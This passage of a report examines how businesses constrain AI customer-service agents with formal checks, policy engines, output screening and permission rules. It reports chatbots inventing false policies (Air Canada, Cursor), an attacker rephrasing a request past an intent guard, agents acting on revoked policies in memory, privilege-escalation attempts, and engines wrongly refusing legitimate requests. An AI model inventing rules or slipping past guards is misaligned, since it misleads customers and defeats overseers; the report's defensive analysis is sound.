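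The results for 14 of the questions bear more directly on invented rules, because the documents didn't answer them. An and colleagues let a model revise its answers up to ten times, using each check's feedback. AWS's check eventually approved an answer to one of the 14 questions. The panel of three judge verdicts approved answers to nine, and three other checks approved answers to all 14.

### Acting on the result

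According to AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application*, the checks return findings but don't block anything. The company has to build its own program to decide whether to send the reply.

The shop also has to make sure the check runs. Two of AWS's three main ways of calling it require a developer to tag the text that needs checking. If the tags are missing, the request succeeds without a check, and the only sign is a zero in a usage counter. The check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average and needs the complete reply, so the shop can't show customers the text as the model writes it. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* adds that the check works only in English and doesn't protect against prompt injection.

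AWS recommends having the model rewrite replies that fail the check. The program gives the model its original reply, the claims in it and the rules they contradict, then checks the new version. It repeats this up to a set limit, usually two to five rounds. An and colleagues tried this with the policies of six businesses, and three rounds raised the share of VALID answers from 9% to 46%. The answers were marked by AWS's own check, so this isn't independent evidence that they became more accurate.

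More than half of the answers still failed, so the shop needs a plan for those. AWS suggests sending either the best version with a warning or a standard message. For refunds the standard message is safer, because a customer may well remember a promised refund and forget the warning.

### Explaining a refusal

The agent also needs a true reason when the policy engine refuses a tool call. Suppose the engine refuses an $89 refund on a 120-day-old order and returns only "denied". If the customer asks why, the model might make up a plausible but false rule, such as "Sale items aren't refundable". Cursor's bot did something similar when it blamed unwanted logouts on a login policy that didn't exist.

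A better denial would read "Order 1207 is 120 days old and the limit is 90 days. Offer to pass the customer to an employee." The model can repeat this, and a check can compare the model's reply with these specifics. Reddy and colleagues' gates already return a reason with each rejection.

When a forbid rule blocks a refund, the shop can easily give the reason because it can prepare an explanation for that rule. Refusing a $620 refund is harder to explain because Cedar refuses it by default, and no single rule caused the refusal. The shop could add a rule that forbids refunds of $500 or more and write an explanation for it.

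If the shop doesn't want to give the reason, for example because it suspects fraud, it should give the agent a fixed sentence to use, such as "I can't approve this refund, but a colleague will review it." Otherwise the agent may make up an explanation.

### Other ways to control a reply

A shop can avoid translating language into logic by having ordinary code make the decision before the agent writes anything. When a customer asks about a refund, the agent calls an eligibility service with the order number. The service looks up the price and date and returns "no, the order is 120 days old and the limit is 90", which the agent passes on to the customer. The shop also doesn't have to rely on the customer for the date.

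The agent may still fail to call the service or misstate its answer. A program can guard against the first mistake by holding back any reply that mentions refunds unless the agent has called the service. Guarding against the second requires either checking the reply's text or using a reply with fixed wording.

With approved wording, a lawyer or manager writes the reply for a sensitive topic, and the program sends it word for word in place of the model's version. Recognising the topic is the hard part. A keyword such as "refund" will miss "can I get my money back?", while a looser match will send the refund reply to customers who asked about something else.

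Another option is to let the agent write freely and screen its outgoing messages. The startup ZeroDrift launched a service that does this, Guard for Agents, in September 2026, as described in Gillin (2026), *ZeroDrift launches service to check agent-generated messages against company policies*. A small language model reads the company's policy documents and lists the rules it finds, and staff choose which to enforce. The agent's program sends each message to ZeroDrift, which charges one cent to check it. Depending on the rule, the service supplies a corrected version, recommends blocking the message or refers it to a person.

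ZeroDrift's model is trained on examples labelled by lawyers, so it should be good at spotting Gillin's example, a message that promises a guaranteed investment return. Telling a true refund deadline from a false one takes more than recognising a forbidden kind of promise. Gillin reports no accuracy figures. The service relies on a language model's judgement, so it can presumably make the same kinds of mistakes as the judges that check tool calls.

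### IBM's five checkpoints

IBM's open-source agent, CUGA, combines several of these ideas. Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues (2026), in *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents*, describe five kinds of policy, each of which acts at a different point in the agent's run:

- An Intent Guard blocks a forbidden request before the agent starts work.
- A Playbook adds step-by-step instructions to the prompt.
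- A Tool Guide adds advice or warnings to a tool's description.
- A Tool Approval holds a tool call until a person confirms it.
- An Output Formatter changes the final reply, and can replace it with approved wording.

In a demonstration, a user asks the agent to delete every contact in a customer database, and the Intent Guard stops the request. An attacker then rephrases the request and gets past the guard. The agent writes code to delete a database, but Tool Approval holds the code for a person to confirm.

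Shlomov and colleagues tested the system on 27 insurance customer-service tasks and 26 back-office tasks. The table shows the share of tasks that agents completed correctly.

| Agent's model | Insurance, no policies | Insurance, with policies | Back office, no policies | Back office, with policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 75% | 100% | 49.2% | 82.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 70% | 96% | 28.5% | 66.2% |
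| Claude Opus 4.5 | 81% | 96% | 50.0% | 68.5% |

The gains are large, but they are weak evidence that enforcement works. In a closer study of the back-office tasks, five policies raised GPT-OSS-120B's success rate from 46.2% to 78.2%. The paper's appendix classifies four of them as Playbooks and one as a Tool Guide, so all five were instructions the model could have ignored. Several also address mistakes on particular test tasks, such as reporting a total when the user wanted an average, and might help less with new tasks. Across both sets of tasks, the policies also increased the agents' token use by 45% to 226%.

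One of the instructions relevant to invented answers listed the questions that none of the agent's tools could answer and told the agent to decline them. Without it, the agent asked users for irrelevant reference numbers or called unrelated tools. Adding the instruction made the agent pass every run of five tasks that it had always failed before.

### Which designs would have caught Air Canada's error?

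Nobody has tested these designs on Air Canada's chatbot, so the answers here are inferences from how each design works. The chatbot told Jake Moffatt that passengers could claim the bereavement fare after travelling, but the airline's policy page ruled this out.

Automated Reasoning checks would probably have caught the chatbot's error. The policy page would become a rule that a passenger who has travelled can't claim. The chatbot's sentence translates easily into the premise "has travelled" and the claim "can claim", so the check would return INVALID. The airline would have needed to load the right page, confirm that the rule was translated correctly, and block replies that failed. The check would have worked just as well if an employee had written the sentence as a scripted answer, and the airline could have run it once before the chatbot went live.

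An eligibility service that looks up bookings would not have helped Moffatt, who asked before buying a ticket. To help, the service would also have had to answer general questions, such as whether a passenger can claim after travelling.

Approved wording would have worked if the approved text was right. "Bereavement" is an unusually good keyword, and the correct policy was already on the website. But if the false sentence was a scripted answer, the airline was already using fixed wording that was wrong.

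A screening service like ZeroDrift's might have caught the error if it had extracted the rule about travel from the policy page and its model had detected the contradiction. A general rule against misleading customers would probably not have been enough.

Most of CUGA's checkpoints would have let the sentence through. Moffatt's question was legitimate, so there were no grounds for an Intent Guard to block it, and there was no tool call for a person to approve. A Playbook with an instruction to consult the policy page first would have made a correct answer more likely, but only an Output Formatter could have replaced a wrong one.

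The one-device rule that Cursor's bot invented would have been harder to catch than Air Canada's error, because companies rarely write down which rules they don't have. If Cursor's policy documents didn't cover devices, Automated Reasoning checks would have had no variable for the claim and would have returned NO_TRANSLATIONS. AWS treats such a reply as off-topic and lists sending it unchecked as one option. Cursor would have done better to tell its bot to send any question its documents didn't cover to a person.

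## Who writes agent permissions and what enforces them

So far, this report has taken the shop's refund rules as given. In a real business, someone has to write them, approve changes and notice when they go out of date.

### A survey of papers and products

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, reviewed 59 academic papers, 21 agent products and 26 security plugins, as of April 2026. The papers came from leading computer science conferences since 2022 and from preprints. The products were widely used agents for coding, operating a computer and business tasks. Wang and colleagues studied the products through public documents, so they would have missed any controls the companies do not disclose. They counted only controls in which a person takes part, for example by writing a rule or approving an action.

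Two researchers independently sorted a random fifth of the papers and products, then agreed on a set of categories. One of them sorted the rest while the other made spot checks.

For each written policy, they recorded the author, who could be an end user, a developer, an administrator, a security expert or a language model. They also recorded the policy's form, such as plain English, a settings file, program code or a special language for security rules. Finally, they recorded what enforces it, from roughly the weakest to the strongest:

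1. The agent's own model reads the policy, and nothing else makes it comply.
2. A second model checks what the agent does.
3. A hook, which is code that the agent's program runs at set points, checks the action.
4. A deterministic engine applies the policy without calling a model.
5. The operating system or cloud platform blocks the action.

Wang and colleagues' main finding is that who writes a policy is linked to what form it takes and how it is enforced. Ordinary users mostly write plain text, such as the CLAUDE.md file that the coding agent Claude Code reads, and trust the model to follow it. The dependable engines use settings files or code written by developers and administrators. None of the 13 papers on writing policies expects end users to write them. Wang and colleagues conclude that users can't get reliable enforcement "without first becoming a developer".

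That conclusion is too strong for the survey's own data. The survey lists four kinds of policy that end users write in products, and only two are plain text that the model itself has to follow. Deterministic engines enforce the other two, Claude Code's list of blocked commands and the permission flags in GitHub's Copilot CLI, and a user can type a flag that forbids a tool without any programming. Enforcement seems to depend more on a rule's form than on its author, since software can apply a list of forbidden commands exactly, whoever wrote it.

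Some of the survey's counts also don't match its tables. The text says 14 of the 21 products let people write policies. The table has 14 entries but only 11 products, because it lists Claude Code three times and Cursor twice, so the share is 52%, not the reported 67%. The text counts five product policies that depend on the model's own compliance, but it names four and the table shows two. With numbers this small, the survey usefully describes how some products work, many of them coding tools, but is weak evidence of a general law.

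A coding agent's user usually owns the files at risk, but the user of the shop's agent is a customer, who should have no say over the refund rules. The shop's manager knows the policy but doesn't program, so might have to write the rules in plain text. AWS says that security, compliance and operations teams can write rules for its engine with the help of its English-to-Cedar translator. Wang and colleagues treat this kind of translation as future research, although AWS's product became generally available the month before their cut-off. But a model can leave rules out when it translates. Wang and colleagues cite AgentSpec, whose model-written rules covered only 71% of the necessary constraints.

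It is also hard to measure how badly plain-text rules fail. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested a one-page rules file and an enforced gate with four coding agents, but the agents rarely tried to cross the boundaries. Without the gate, agents with a neutral file crossed a boundary in 4 of 60 runs. In 30 runs involving software packages, none did, whether they had the rules file or no file. An error in the test script also put the gate in front of three other boundaries in every run with the rules file, so the experiment can't show whether the file alone would have stopped agents from crossing them.

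### Findings that newer products have changed

Wang and colleagues found no product that, like Google's research system Sapien, writes or rewrites its policies while the agent works. Dogwood, which AWS released in August, doesn't do this either. A Dogwood rule can allow an agent's first transfer and refuse its third, but the text of the rule stays the same, so it is still a fixed policy by the survey's definition. With Dogwood, a business no longer needs policies that change just to account for what the agent has already done, but it still needs something else to write narrower permissions for each new task.

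The survey also found no product that checks an agent's actions against the user's request, but Google's user-intent check does this and was in preview by November.

### Which rules can have firm enforcement

In *From Alignment to Access Control*, Baracaldo, a researcher at IBM, maps policies on two scales. One runs from fuzzy to precise definitions. The other runs from soft enforcement, which relies on a model and may fail, to hard enforcement, which is deterministic. The text announces five regions on this map but describes four:

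- Precise rules with hard enforcement, which is where a business should want its precise rules to be.
- Fuzzy rules with soft enforcement, which is the best anyone can do for goals such as stopping a model from flattering users.
- Precise rules that a business merely puts in a prompt, although a hard mechanism exists. This is the "Pretty Please" region.
- A middle region in which software breaks a complex instruction into small steps, checks the model's work on each one and has it redo any that fail.

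The shop's refund cap is precise enough for code to check, so it belongs in the first region. If the shop leaves the cap in the prompt, the rule is just as precise but falls into the "Pretty Please" region.

"Be fair to loyal customers" is fuzzy, so it belongs in the second region, where a judge model or an employee decides each case. The shop could make part of it precise by giving anyone with ten past orders 120 days to claim a refund. Code can enforce that part, but it can't decide what to do for a customer with nine orders whose parcel arrived late.

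Baracaldo recommends hard enforcement wherever the definition supports it, which is good advice for the refund cap. But this advice doesn't cover when a business should narrow a fuzzy rule to make it enforceable, and the ten-order rule, for example, might be unfair even though it would be perfectly reliable.

"Do not mislead" is fuzzy too, but some misleading statements contradict a precise rule. If the agent gives the wrong refund deadline, AWS's Automated Reasoning checks may catch the error and have the model rewrite the reply, so this part of the rule falls in the middle region. A judge model or a person is needed to catch replies that mislead by leaving something out or sounding too certain.

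Baracaldo adds a third question of where in the system the check runs. The location matters for "do not mislead" because a gateway that inspects only tool calls can't enforce that rule, however well someone defines it.

Soft rules can also conflict with hard ones. If a long-standing customer asks for a refund on day 95, fairness suggests granting it, but the shop's 90-day limit requires refusing it. Baracaldo found no method that offers formal guarantees for such conflicts. Hospitals handle emergencies with a break-the-glass policy, which lets an emergency doctor open a patient's chart that the normal rules would keep closed. The shop could similarly let a manager, but not the agent, approve a late refund and record the reason.

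### Who owns a rule

The finance manager might be responsible for the shop's $500 limit, and the head of customer service for the 90-day limit. A developer can write both rules but shouldn't choose the numbers.

Microsoft uses a similar division for agents that help run its data-centre networks. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes how each team that runs a tool keeps that tool's access rules in its own file. A required reviewer must approve each proposed rule change, which then takes effect within 30 seconds. Some limits apply to the whole platform, and the tool teams can't override them.

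Microsoft controlled the rules centrally for the first three months. After tool teams began writing them, the median time to change a policy fell from 5.3 days to 0.8, and conflicts between policies fell from 8.2 a month to 1.4. Some of this improvement may have come from growing experience with a new system. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that the arrangement also relies on every tool team knowing enough about security to write sound rules.

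Rules without a clear owner may go unrevised. In *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, Madatha (2026) examined 6,145 configuration files for AI agents, mostly instructions for coding agents, in public code repositories. Of these, 58% had not changed since they were added, partly because many were only a few months old. But people also changed them less often than the files that automate building and testing software (0.4 changes per month against 0.6). Only 0.5% of the agent files declared any permissions, compared with 33% of the automation files, though Madatha calls this comparison indicative because it rests on 31 agent files. Companies that have bought a policy engine may well maintain their rules better.

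Some permissions never go through a review. Many products that ask users to approve an agent's actions offer an "always allow" button. Wang and colleagues warn that each click adds a lasting permission that users rarely remove.

### When the published policy and the enforced rule differ

Suppose the shop cuts its refund period from 90 days to 60 and updates the policy engine but forgets the help page. The agent reads the page and tells a customer who bought a jumper 75 days ago that they can get a refund, but the engine then blocks it.

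A customer who relied on the shop's help page would have a complaint similar to the one in the Air Canada case, though that case did not involve a rule hidden inside a policy engine. Until someone fixes the mismatch, the shop would be wise to honour the page.

The opposite mistake is harder to notice because no customer complains. If the page lists 60 days and the engine still allows 90, the shop pays refunds it no longer owes. An enforced rule can also be too loose from the start. In the *NOMOS* travel tests, an attacker's calendar event got through because the enforced rule was weaker than the written clause it came from.

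The shop can avoid most of these mismatches by storing the number of days in one place that the help page, the agent's prompt and the engine all read from. It can also test requests on day 60 and day 61 after every change.

Old policies can also survive in an agent's memory. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tested whether agents still followed withdrawn policies that remained in their notes. On two vulnerable memory systems, agents acted on them in 468 of 540 runs when no rule in the prompt covered the action. In separate scenarios with such a rule, they took the unsafe action in 116 of 900 runs. Filtering what the agents retrieved from memory reduced both figures to zero. The shop's engine would still refuse a refund under a withdrawn policy, but the agent might already have promised it.

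A company that enforces one rule in several places has to check that the rule works in each. Shaw (2026), in *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, sent the same test requests through four enforcement points connected to one policy engine in a system Shaw built. The decisions matched in all 1,865 comparisons, but five other test requests exposed a fault. One rule limited a search to 100 results. When a request specified 10³⁰ results, three enforcement points passed it to the engine, which refused it. The fourth couldn't process so large a number and never sent the request to the engine. The system fails open by default, so the fourth point didn't stop the request. The rule and the engine were both correct, so nobody would have found the fault by reading the policy.

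### Figures from deployed engines

A search for independent measurements of deployed policy engines found none. The available figures come from the people who built the systems.

In the longest deployment, Microsoft's system governed more than 20 agents over eight months, according to Malik and colleagues. They report that it detected 47 attempts to gain extra privileges and blocked them all. It refused 0.3% of legitimate operations and allowed no unauthorised changes. Most refusals concerned the values of a call's arguments, which suggests that permission to use a tool is often too coarse a rule by itself.

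These results are encouraging but have weaknesses. The 47 attempts don't include any that the system failed to detect, and the paper doesn't explain how Microsoft identified wrongful refusals. The agents also had no permission to change core network systems and had to hand such work to pre-written workflows. The absence of unauthorised changes is therefore better evidence for a broad ban than for detailed rules. The paper reports a workload of 450 operations a day, so a 0.3% rate would mean one or two wrongful refusals daily.

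Wrongful refusals are harder to count than refusals overall because someone has to judge each case. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) makes this point about its own monitoring, and doesn't treat the rate at which the system blocks requests as an error rate.

*The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) reports a smaller trial, in which its engine blocked all 13 attacks and none of 267 legitimate calls over seven days. With so few calls, the true rate of wrongful refusals could still be about 1%, and the paper warns against treating the trial as a full field test.

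*Owner-Harm* (2026) provides rare evidence of what fixed rules miss in real use. Its developers ran a new checker alongside an existing rule-based system for 11 days, without letting it block anything. Across 30,204 calls, the checker flagged 157 that the rules had allowed and wrongly flagged 4 others. Most of the 157 involved an agent reading data and then sending it to someone outside the group the owner trusts. If the checker was right about the 157, the rules let through a bad call about once in every 190 calls. But the lead developer reviewed only a sample of the flagged calls, and did so knowing the checker's verdict.

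A vendor could truthfully advertise a low rate of wrongful refusals or a high rate of stopped attacks by changing how much risk its engine tolerates, so neither rate means much without the other. *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (2026) tested an engine at different risk tolerances in the laboratory. The strictest setting stopped 99.9% of attacks but refused 90% of legitimate requests. The most lenient setting refused 3.6% of legitimate requests but stopped 74% of attacks.

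The search also found no figures on how often businesses abandon their rules. In *Reducing false positives in AI workflows*, a post from the software company Speakeasy, Gowda (2026) argues that people learn to ignore a policy that constantly flags safe requests. This is a vendor's opinion, but a plausible one. A shop could check for the problem by giving an employee a random sample of allowed and refused refunds from its records, with the engine's decisions removed, and asking which ones the shop should have paid.
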